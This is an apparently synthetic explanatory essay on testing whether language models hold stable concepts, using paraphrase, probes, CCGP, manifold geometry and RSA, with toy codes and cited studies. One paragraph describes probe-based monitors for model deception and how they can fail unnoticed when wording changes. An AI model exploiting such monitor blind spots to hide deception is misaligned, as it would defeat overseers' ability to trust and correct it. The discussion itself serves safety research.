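# Stable internal representations as a test of whether a language model holds concepts

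## What a concept is and how a model's internal states are read

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. Such models now answer questions, write software and hold conversations. Researchers disagree about whether they do so with anything that deserves the name of a concept, or only with well-practised responses to familiar wording. One way to investigate is to change the wording of an input, keep its meaning, and see whether the model's internal states stay the same in the respects that matter. Three sentences illustrate the idea:

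- The cup is on the table.
- On the table stands the cup.
- The table is on the cup.

"The cup is on the table" and "On the table stands the cup" describe the same scene with different verbs and word order. "The table is on the cup" has exactly the same words as the first sentence but describes a different scene. If what matters is where the cup is, a model should group the first two sentences. A program that only counted shared words would group the first and third.

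The surface form of an input is its wording, spelling, language or layout. Rewriting "The cup is on the table" as "On the table stands the cup" is a meaning-preserving change. A lexical distractor is a text that shares most of its words with another but means something different, such as "The table is on the cup." Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives more extreme examples of both. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" give the same advice but share no words, while removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. Few paraphrases preserve meaning perfectly, and even "stands" gives slightly more information about the cup than "is" does.

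### What a concept has to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) introduces concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and describes a long dispute over what they are. The default view in cognitive science is that a concept is a mental representation, an item inside the thinker that stands for something. Some philosophers hold instead that a concept is an ability, so that having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Others, following the logician Gottlob Frege, take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words rather than anything in a head. Experimenters can look for representations inside a model or test abilities in its behaviour, but they can't measure abstract objects directly, so experiments on language models mostly proceed as if one of the first two views were right.

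Philosophers and psychologists expect concepts to do much the same things, whatever they take concepts to be. The most obvious is sorting. A concept groups varied cases together, so a penguin counts as a bird although it does not fly. But sorting alone is not enough for having a concept, as Shea (2024) points out in *Concepts*. English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having any representation of the sound "r" that they could use in deliberate thought.

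Many theorists therefore add that concepts must recombine. The best-known version of this requirement is the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in 1982. In Shea's example, someone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think that Anji loves Bryce or that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other individual they have a concept of in either place. By the same standard, a system that could represent a cup on a table but not a table on a cup would lack the concept of one thing being on another. Philosophers still dispute exactly what the constraint should require, as *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes, so failure on one bizarre combination does not necessarily show that a system lacks the concepts involved.

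Concepts also support inference. Someone who thinks of an animal as a whale tends to conclude that it is a mammal, and someone who understands that the cup is on the table can conclude that the table is under the cup. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives a deliberately undemanding account of concepts in artificial networks that requires neither consciousness nor mental states. On this account, a network shows through its patterns of internal activity that it has a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under the concept. It has the concept's meaning to the extent that it represents some of the concept's inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur.

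A test of stability measures sorting best. Rewordings check whether the model treats varied cases of one meaning alike, and distractors check that the sorting is not too coarse. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the distinction between sensitivity and specificity. Their example is an internal component of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It becomes active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and even for pictures, which shows sensitivity. A component for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond this way. But this component's strongest activity occurs only when the input involves this particular bridge, which rules out those alternatives and shows specificity.

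Comparing representations can only partly test recombination. Swapping "cup" and "table" shows whether two arrangements of the same parts receive different internal states. To test whether the parts recombine freely, an experimenter would have to try many objects in both positions and check that the model uses the same code for "on" with all of them. Inference is even harder to test this way, because two sentences may have nearly identical representations that have no effect on the model's later processing, and comparing the representations with each other would not detect this.

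On the theories of reference that Shea surveys, what a concept is about depends partly on facts outside the thinker, so internal measurements alone cannot establish it. For example, a person who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that two models can have similar internal geometry while being sensitive to different properties of the input. In Räz's example, a network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. A good stability score is therefore evidence about only part of what it takes to have a concept.

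### How to read a model's internal states

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the cup and table example. They took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and gave each a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version with the same structure ("The author saved the lawyer"). They then measured which version's internal representation was closer to the original's in four models.

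**Tokens, layers and activations.** A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates them, partly through components called attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers near "mud" and "fish" than near "money". The numbers at a given layer are the activations, and together they form the model's representation of the input at that layer. The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (numbers set during training) has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

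**Sentence-level summaries.** A model produces one list for each token in "The cup is on the table", but comparing sentences requires one list per sentence. Researchers usually take the last token's list or the average over all tokens. The last token is a natural choice because in most current models information flows only forwards, so no earlier token can reflect the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues used the list for the full stop in three of their models and found no qualitative difference when they averaged instead.

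**Cosine similarity.** Two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, define two arrows in a space with many dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between the arrows measures how alike their directions are:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The value is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A few very large activations can dominate it, so Denning and colleagues first rescaled each activation using its average and spread over a large set of ordinary sentences.

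The reversed sentence lay closer to the original than the passive did in all four models: BERT and GPT-2 Small (a little over 100 million parameters each), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). "The author saved the lawyer" even lay closer to "The lawyer saved the author" than "The attorney rescued the writer" did, which suggests that much of the closeness came from shared words. People who rated the same pairs judged the passive more similar to the original than the reversal. If the same holds for the sentences about the cup and the table, these models group the wrong pair. The models are small or old by current standards, and the result should not be assumed to hold for larger ones without testing them.

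Cosine similarity could also miss the information about who saved whom, because it weighs all the activations together and that information might occupy only a few of them. Several other tools look for such information or test what effect it has.

**Probes and AUC.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's representations, such as whether the cup or the table is on top. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a more varied set of sentences and found little evidence of the roles in the layer activations of any of the four models, although some attention heads in BERT carried the information.

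A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's internal state, but the model may not use it. **Activation patching** tests whether it does. An experimenter can run the model on "The cup is on the table", copy in an internal state from a separate run on "The table is on the cup", and see whether the answer to "Which is on top?" changes. If it does, the copied state affected the answer.

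**Steering** means adding a vector to a model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction. In a well-known example that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge component at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The component evidently affected the model's output as well as correlating with its input.

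**Sparse autoencoders.** Models appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, so a single neuron seldom has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The bridge component came from such a dictionary. Beckmann and Queloz note that the method's reliability is still debated, since the features can fail to generalise beyond the autoencoder's training data or can reflect statistical artefacts.

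### Why answers alone do not settle the question

Simply asking the model where the cup is may not show whether it used the sentence, because cups stand on tables in a great deal of text. A program that ignored word order would answer correctly for "The cup is on the table" and give the same answer for "The table is on the cup". Language models make similar mistakes. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions to contradict the originals and left the accompanying passages unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about short texts, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions. Models can also recall whole solutions from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original human repair or verbatim details of the problem statement for some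 tasks in that benchmark of software faults.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why ordinary exams may not show whether a model understands a concept. A few well-chosen questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited range of ways. The same questions are valid for a model only if it misunderstands concepts in similar ways. Memorisation is not the only problem, because models also fail on one wording of a question and succeed on an equivalent one. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this in 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

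A wrong answer can be just as misleading, because the model's internal states may still distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who married a person. For each question they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher, a measure closely related to AUC. Knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, when answers were scored by a probe on the internal states than when they were scored by the model's own output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the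 probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe had learned from about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four kinds of fact, so some of the skill may be the probe's rather than the model's. The experiment also used only one phrasing of each question, to save computation, although the definition of knowledge averages over all phrasings. The result is good evidence that a model's internal states and its answers can diverge, but it does not show whether the internal state would stay the same if the question were reworded.

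That open question matters for safety. If a model's outputs can differ from what its internal states encode, a developer worried about deception has a reason to monitor those states directly. The monitor is typically a probe trained on statements labelled true or false, or on honest and deceptive replies, and then applied to new conversations. This assumes that the model encodes truth or deception the same way when the wording, language or format changes. If the encoding shifts, the probe still produces a score, and that score looks the same as a reliable one. A probe with an AUC near 1 on short English statements could perform at chance on long dialogues or computer code, and its builders would find out only by testing it on them.

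## Three kinds of stability and how they are related

A model's internal state can be stable under rewording in three senses. The activations may barely change. They may change a lot while a probe trained on the original wording still works. Or that probe may fail, but a new one trained on both wordings could still tell the meanings apart. A model can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, so a claim of stability is unclear without a definition.

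An imaginary model with only two activations is enough to show the differences. Let *c* stand for the meaning of a sentence, with *c* = +1 if the cup is on top and *c* = −1 if the table is. Let *f* stand for the wording, with *f* = +1 for the usual word order ("The cup is on the table", "The table is on the cup") and *f* = −1 for the inverted order ("On the table stands the cup", "On the cup stands the table"). A code is a rule that turns each sentence into a pair of activations. Four codes will serve as examples throughout:

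| Code | Rule | Cup on top, usual order | Cup on top, inverted | Table on top, usual order | Table on top, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | (*c*, 0.1*f*) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, −0.1) |
| Stretched | (*c*, 3*f*) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| Flipped | (*cf*, 3*f*) | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Constant | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

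The stretched and flipped codes use exactly the same four points. The only difference is that the two inverted sentences have swapped places.

### Representation robustness

Write Φ(*x*) for the representation of an input *x* at some layer, and *T* for a change of surface form. The representation of *x* is robust to within a distance ε if

‖Φ(*T*(*x*)) − Φ(*x*)‖ ≤ ε for every meaning-preserving change *T*,

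where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. In practice nobody can try every change, so an experiment gives a value of ε only for the kinds of rewording it included.

The constant code, which gives every input the same representation, is perfectly robust (ε = 0) but holds no concept. Robustness must therefore be paired with discriminability, which requires an input *y* with a different meaning to lie further from *x* than rewordings of *x* do. These distances are meaningful only relative to each other, because doubling every activation in a model doubles both.

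In the compact code, rewording a sentence moves it by 0.2 and changing its meaning moves it by 2, so the code is robust and discriminating. In the stretched code, rewording a sentence moves it by 6 and changing its meaning moves it by only 2. Cosine similarity shows the same pattern, at −0.8 between two wordings of one meaning and 0.8 between two meanings in the same wording. Denning and colleagues found this pattern with their lawyers and authors.

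Yet the first activation of the stretched code is exactly *c*, so the meaning is fully present and easy to find. Wording contributes far more than meaning to both distance and cosine. Rescaling each activation by its spread, as Denning and colleagues did, would only partly fix this. The stretched code would become (*c*, *f*), where rewording a sentence and changing its meaning each move it by 2. If ten activations carried the wording for every one that carried the meaning, rewording would move the sentence about three times as far as changing its meaning, even after rescaling (2√10, or 6.3, against 2).

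### Abstraction stability

A second approach tests whether the same internal code for a concept works in new conditions, regardless of how far the activations move. "Abstraction stability" is a convenient name for this, though the phrase has no settled definition. The most careful formal treatment comes from neuroscience. For *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses followed one of two sets of rules, which the researchers called contexts, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions.

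The researchers trained a linear classifier on some of the conditions to tell the contexts apart, then tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-out conditions is the **cross-condition generalization performance**, or CCGP. This is a stricter test than ordinary decoding, in which the classifier trains on every condition and only the individual trials are new. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were placed at random in the space of activity.

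For a language model, the conditions can be different wordings. In the stretched code, a probe trained on the usual word order learns that a positive first activation means the cup is on top, and it is right about both inverted sentences. In the flipped code, the probe learns the same rule from the same two points but is wrong about both inverted sentences. A new probe trained on the inverted order in the flipped code would learn the opposite rule and be right every time. An experimenter who trained and tested a separate probe for each wording would therefore see perfect scores for both codes and could not tell from them that one code reverses.

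Guessing would give a transferred probe 50% accuracy, so one that is always wrong, or reliably below chance, shows that the information is present with its sign reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports something similar in human brains. A classifier learned to tell the left of a screen from the right using activity related to a person's own position. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen. For the prey the person had not chosen, it scored 0.32, which the study interprets as an inverted axis. The study also notes that a simple linear relation between two sets of activity patterns does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer. The flipped code is an example, because changing the sign of both activations turns the pattern for either sentence in the usual order into the pattern for its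 inverted version.

CCGP also depends on which conditions the probe is trained on. Bernardi and colleagues average it over every possible choice. With four sentences, the average includes probes trained on one usual sentence about the cup and one inverted sentence about the table, which differ in both meaning and wording. In the stretched code, such a probe learns the larger difference, which is wording, and gets both remaining sentences wrong. The stretched code therefore scores 100% when the split is by wording but 50% on the full average. The compact code scores 100% on both measures, and the flipped code scores 0% on both. Without knowing the split, it is hard to interpret a report that a probe transferred or failed to transfer.

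**Parallelism** measures something closely related without training a classifier. Take one condition from each side of the distinction and draw the arrow from one to the other:

*v*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ) / ‖*p*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ‖,

where *p*ᵢ is the average representation in a condition with *c* = +1 and *n*ᵢ the average in the condition with *c* = −1 paired with it. Each *v*ᵢ is a coding direction. The parallelism score is the average cosine between all pairs of coding directions, for whichever way of pairing up the conditions makes that average highest. In the stretched code the arrow from "table on top" to "cup on top" points the same way in both word orders, so the score is 1. In the flipped code the arrows point in opposite directions and the score is −1. For random points in a space with many dimensions it is near 0.

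High parallelism usually goes with high CCGP, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee high CCGP. For example, the four conditions might lie at the corners of a slanted parallelogram, as in the code (*c* + 3*f*, 3*f*). In the usual order, the first activation is 4 for the cup on top and 2 for the table on top, so a probe trained there puts its threshold at 3. In the inverted order the values are −2 and −4, so the probe classifies both as "table". Its direction is still right, but its threshold is too high for the inverted order. AUC would not reveal this problem, because within the inverted order the probe still ranks the cup sentence above the table sentence and gets a perfect score of 1. Studies can therefore disagree about whether the same probe transfers, depending on whether they report AUC or accuracy.

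The monkey recordings show that ordinary decoding can succeed when transfer fails. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a classifier trained on all conditions could decode the context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, another prefrontal area, ordinary decoding of context was equally accurate shortly before the image appeared, and CCGP was about 0.8.

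Bernardi and colleagues found a more extreme gap in a small artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Classifiers trained on the network's last hidden layer learned all of them with accuracy close to 1, but only the two divisions the network was trained to report had a CCGP significantly above chance. If decodability were enough for having a concept, the network would have had 33 concepts that correspond to nothing in its task.

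Transfer can also develop while decodability stays the same. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found no change in how well a classifier could decode shape from neural recordings as learning progressed, but decoding across two sets of stimuli improved. The correlation between neurons' preferences in the two sets rose from 0.15, which was not significant, to 0.48.

Bernardi and colleagues also argue that the geometry matters for behaviour. CCGP for context was significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant. But ordinary decoding fell nearly as much, by 0.063 and 0.053 in the two prefrontal areas, compared with 0.069 and 0.065 for CCGP. The main difference is that the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain. The data are consistent with transfer tracking behaviour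 better than decodability does, but they do not establish it.

### Manifold invariance

Both approaches so far compare particular inputs or conditions. A third starts from the whole set of representations that a model gives to one concept, the concept manifold:

*M*₊ = {Φ(*x*) : *x* expresses *c* = +1}, and likewise *M*₋ for *c* = −1.

Manifold invariance requires these sets to stay separate even if their members move around inside them. The usual criterion is linear separability, which means that there is a direction *w* and a threshold *b* such that *w* · *z* > *b* for every point *z* in *M*₊ and *w* · *z* < *b* for every *z* in *M*₋. Geometrically, a flat plane separates the sets. In mathematics a manifold is a smooth surface, but a few dozen paraphrases give only a scatter of points. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, note that neuroscientists also use the word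 loosely for such point clouds.

The idea comes from the study of vision. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, consider all the patterns of activity that one face could produce on the retina as it turns, comes closer or moves into different light. Together these patterns form a curved surface. The surfaces for two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They do not cross, so the patterns contain enough information to tell the faces apart, but no flat plane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox argue that the later stages of the visual system untangle the surfaces until a plane can. In experiments they describe, linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the activity of about 200 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage, despite changes in the object's position and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated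 population of the same size from V1, an early stage.

A population of neurons can untangle identity even if its individual neurons also respond to pose and position. DiCarlo and Cox simulated one population in which every neuron responded only to identity, which collapses each face's surface to a point. In a second population, the neurons' responses also varied with pose. The surfaces were spread out but flat, so a plane could still separate them, and the pose could still be read from the responses. They favour this second arrangement because an animal needs to know where things are and which way they face, as well as what they are. Their argument rests partly on simulated neurons, and they say they did not know how to generate such responses from real images.

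The compact code resembles the collapsed arrangement, and the stretched code resembles the flattened one. The flattened arrangement suits a language model for a similar reason. To continue a French sentence, the model has to represent that the sentence is French, so a representation of meaning alone would be a poor basis for predicting the next word.

The flipped code fails the test of separability. Its two "cup on top" sentences are at (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and its two "table on top" sentences are at (−1, 3) and (1, −3). If a straight line separated the two pairs, the segment joining each pair would lie entirely on that pair's side of the line. But the two segments cross at (0, 0), so no straight line can separate the four sentences by meaning.

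Adding a small third activation, equal to 0.1*c*, to the flipped code removes this failure, because a plane across that activation sorts all four sentences. A probe trained on all four can find that plane. A probe trained only on the usual order relies mostly on the first activation, which differs more than the third, and still gets both inverted sentences wrong. Separability is therefore an easier test to pass than transfer, and it becomes easier as the number of activations grows.

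According to *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017), a plane through the origin can almost always separate *P* randomly labelled points in *N* dimensions if *P*/*N* is below 2, and almost never if it is above 2. This holds when *P* and *N* are large and the points lie in general position. A layer of Llama 2 has 4,096 activations, so the limit is about 8,000 sentences. With only a few hundred sentences, an experimenter could expect to find a plane for any labelling. Finding one for the true labels therefore shows nothing unless the plane also works on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

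**Manifold capacity** turns the same limit into a measure of how well a representation keeps many concepts apart. Chung and colleagues replace the *P* points with *P* manifolds and give each manifold, as a whole, a random label of +1 or −1. The capacity α is the largest value of *P*/*N* at which a plane can still, with high probability, put every manifold entirely on its correct side. If each manifold varies along *D* dimensions, then

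2/(1 + 2*D*) ≤ α ≤ 2.

The upper end applies to manifolds that have shrunk to points, and the lower end to manifolds that extend without limit in all *D* directions. With 4,096 activations and *D* = 10, the range is about 390 to about 8,000 concepts.

Where a representation falls in that range depends mainly on the radius and dimension of its manifolds, which Chung and colleagues define in terms of the separating plane. Of all the planes that sort the manifolds correctly, take the one with the widest margin. For each manifold there is an anchor point, a single point that could stand in for the whole manifold without changing the plane. It is often where the manifold touches the margin. Rearranging the other manifolds moves the plane and so moves the anchor. Averaging over random arrangements gives

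*R*² = ⟨‖*s*‖²⟩ and *D*_M = ⟨(*t* · *ŝ*)²⟩,

where *s* is the position of the anchor relative to the manifold's centre, *ŝ* is its direction, and *t* is a random vector that represents the effect of the other manifolds. Lengths are relative to the distance of the centre from the origin. The **manifold radius** *R* is therefore the typical distance from centre to anchor, and the **manifold dimension** *D*_M measures over how many directions the anchors spread. For a small ball these are just its ordinary radius and dimension.

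For other shapes, the manifold dimension can be much smaller than the number of directions in which the manifold varies. Chung and colleagues give the example of ellipsoids with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. If the ellipsoids are fairly small, their manifold dimension is only about 14. If a concept's representation moved a long way with ten features of the wording and a little with many more, the small movements would hardly affect its separability.

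When the manifold dimension is high and the radius is not small, capacity is roughly (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*_M. With *D*_M = 100 and *R* = 1, a layer of 4,096 activations could hold about 80 freely separable concepts. Halving the radius raises this to about 200, while halving the dimension raises it to about 160. Chung and Abbott highlight this trade-off because two representations can have the same capacity for different reasons, one with wide manifolds in a few directions and the other with narrow manifolds in many.

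The formulas may be inaccurate for real concepts. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) states that they assume the centres of the manifolds have random locations and orientations, but the representations of "cat" and "dog" are presumably not placed at random with respect to each other. The measured dimension of a point cloud should also grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points, according to *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021). If so, 1,000 paraphrases of each sentence would give three times the dimension that 10 would, even if the model were the same. Comparisons between layers or models therefore need the same number of paraphrases in each.

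### Comparing whole patterns of distance

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) characterises a representation by its distance matrix, the table of distances between all pairs of inputs (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). The researcher then calculates the correlation between this matrix and the one a hypothesis predicts. If the representation were organised purely by meaning, the predicted distance would be 0 for two sentences with the same meaning and 1 for two with different meanings. If it were organised purely by wording, the predicted distance would be 0 for two sentences with the same word order and 1 for two with different orders.

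The four sentences about the cup and the table make six pairs. For the compact code, the Pearson correlation with the meaning matrix is 1.00 to two decimal places. For the stretched code, it is −0.44, and the correlation with the wording matrix is 1.00. RSA scores would thus suggest that the stretched code is organised by wording, which is correct in the sense that most of the distance comes from wording. But the flipped code gets almost the same scores, −0.56 for meaning and 1.00 for wording, even though a probe transfers perfectly to the other word order in the stretched code and is always wrong in the flipped code. RSA has the same weakness as the distances it is computed from, so a low RSA score for meaning is poor evidence that a model has no consistent code for it.

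### Which property implies which

The results for the four codes are as follows. The transfer row gives the accuracy of a probe trained on one word order and tested on the other.

| Measure | Compact | Stretched | Flipped | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, same meaning and different wording | 0.2 | 6 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Distance, different meaning and same wording | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
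| Parallelism | 1 | 1 | −1 | undefined |
| One straight line sorts all four sentences | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA correlation with meaning | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.56 | undefined |

Robustness with enough discriminability guarantees separability. Suppose every rewording of a sentence lies within ε of it, and the same holds for a second sentence with a different meaning. If the two original sentences are more than 2ε apart, the plane halfway between them and perpendicular to the line joining them is more than ε from each. No rewording can reach that plane, so it separates the two sets. The converse fails in the stretched code, where a line separates the sentences by meaning even though rewordings of the same sentence lie far apart.

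The guarantee covers only two meanings at a time. If a model represented "cold", "warm" and "hot" as three tight clusters in a row, a plane could separate any two of them, but no single plane could separate "warm" from both of the others. A linear probe for "warm" would therefore fail even though the representation was robust and discriminating.

Transfer requires a greater distance between the originals. If a probe learns from one rewording of each sentence, its plane runs halfway between those two points, each of which may be up to ε from its original. A new rewording may then be up to 2ε from the training point that shares its meaning, and its distance from the other training point may be up to 2ε less than the distance between the originals. The probe is therefore guaranteed to classify every new rewording correctly only if the originals are more than 4ε apart. The compact code meets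 this condition, with ε = 0.2 and a distance of 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the stretched code falls far short of it and still transfers perfectly.

If a probe trained on one wording sorts both that wording and a new one without error, a single plane separates the two meanings across both wordings, so perfect transfer implies separability. Separability does not imply perfect transfer, as the flipped code with its extra activation shows. Parallel coding directions do not imply transfer either, because the threshold may be wrong for the new wording. Transfer does not require exactly parallel directions, since a probe can still work after the code rotates considerably, as long as the two meanings stay on the correct sides of its threshold.

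Therefore, if the representations are not close together, a probe might still transfer, and if a probe does not transfer, some other plane might still separate the concepts. But if the representations are close enough together relative to the distance between meanings, both weaker properties follow.

### Stability across inputs and agreement across models

These properties all belong to a single model, but the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, concerns several models. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps predict its effects elsewhere. For example, a gear's angle is enough to predict how it will turn its neighbours, without the positions of its atoms. The hypothesis is that many different minds and learning systems will converge on the same summaries because the structure of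 the world favours them. If so, separately trained models should develop similar concepts, which should often resemble human ones.

RSA is a natural tool for testing such agreement. Two models may have different numbers of activations, with no obvious way to match those in one to those in the other. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing distance matrices avoids this problem because both matrices have one row and one column for each input, so a researcher can correlate them directly.

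But agreement between models does not show that either is stable. If two models both used the flipped code, their distance matrices would be identical, with a correlation of 1, but in each model a probe trained on one word order would fail on the other. Stability does not imply agreement either. One model might group whales with fish and another with mammals, and each could keep its grouping through every paraphrase and translation. A probe for "fish" could then transfer perfectly across wordings in both models but classify whales differently in each.

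## The case that models hold concepts that survive rewording

A language model's training data repeats the same content in many forms. Thousands of texts in dozens of languages mention, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. A model could learn this fact once and use it everywhere if it first converted every phrasing into a common internal code. That would take fewer parameters than learning the fact separately for each phrasing, so researchers who believe that models hold concepts expect training to favour a common code. Several groups report finding one.

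A model would need fewer circuits to translate words if it represented each concept the same way in every language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) compare two ways a model could translate single words. If its representation of a concept depended on the input language, it would need a separate circuit for every pair of input and output languages, or 90 circuits for ten languages. If the representation were the same in every language, it would need only one circuit per output language, or ten in total. Anthropic describes the alternative to shared representations as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. Shared representations would also explain why safety training in English alone carries over to other languages, an observation that Dumas and colleagues cite.

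Supporters of this view claim that the part of a representation that carries the meaning is the same across wordings, and that the model uses that part. They can accept that rewording changes the representation as a whole a lot.

### Codes shared across languages

Dumas and colleagues tested the idea with activation patching in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). Each prompt gave five single-word translations and then a new word to translate. In one run the model translated a word such as "book" from German to Italian, and in another a word such as "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the internal state at the last token of the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese run, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it tended to answer "lemon" in Italian, and from layer 17 onwards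 "book" in Italian. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, and at layers 12 to 16 an experimenter can change the language without changing the concept.

To change the concept without changing the language, they instead patched the last token of the word to be translated. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book". But this result fits both accounts of translation, because the model might have recognised the copied state as a German word and used a German-to-Chinese circuit.

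Averaging can distinguish the two accounts, as the stretched and flipped codes show. In the stretched code, the average of the two wordings of "cup on top" is (1, 0), which keeps the meaning and loses the wording. In the flipped code, the average is (0, 0), which is also the average for "table on top", so the meaning is lost. Dumas and colleagues averaged the state for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages and patched in the average. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages did not, so the gain did not come simply from smoothing out differences between prompts. Averaging over languages also helped in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B.

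One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the Chinese word itself may have contributed to the gain. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up experiment, where they took states averaged over prompts that contained no French and patched them into a prompt that asked for a definition in French. Llama 2's definitions came about as close to dictionary definitions as the ones it gave when prompted directly. However, the concepts were all simple and mostly easy to picture. The researchers did not test words that have no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

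Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for features that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses across languages. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret and similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They traced which features influenced the answer when the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the influential features in all three.

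They then replaced features in the real model. When they swapped the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed only the language of the answer. So the operation, the word it applies to and the language can vary separately, which is a small instance of the free recombination that the generality constraint requires.

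Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the synonym swap required setting features to six times their natural strength. A more systematic measurement supports the same conclusion. For each paragraph and its translation, they divided the number of features that became active somewhere in both by the number active in either. In the middle layers, this overlap was well above the overlap for unrelated paragraphs, while features in the first and last layers were highly specific to a language. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. However, the multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages,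 and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output.

### From languages to code and mathematics

Human languages share much of their structure, so a representation that survives translation may not survive a bigger change. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) therefore wrote out 18 reasoning concepts, such as the greatest common divisor and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q"), in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. With three instances of each concept, this made 324 texts. They recorded the last token's activations in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters that had not been tuned to follow instructions.

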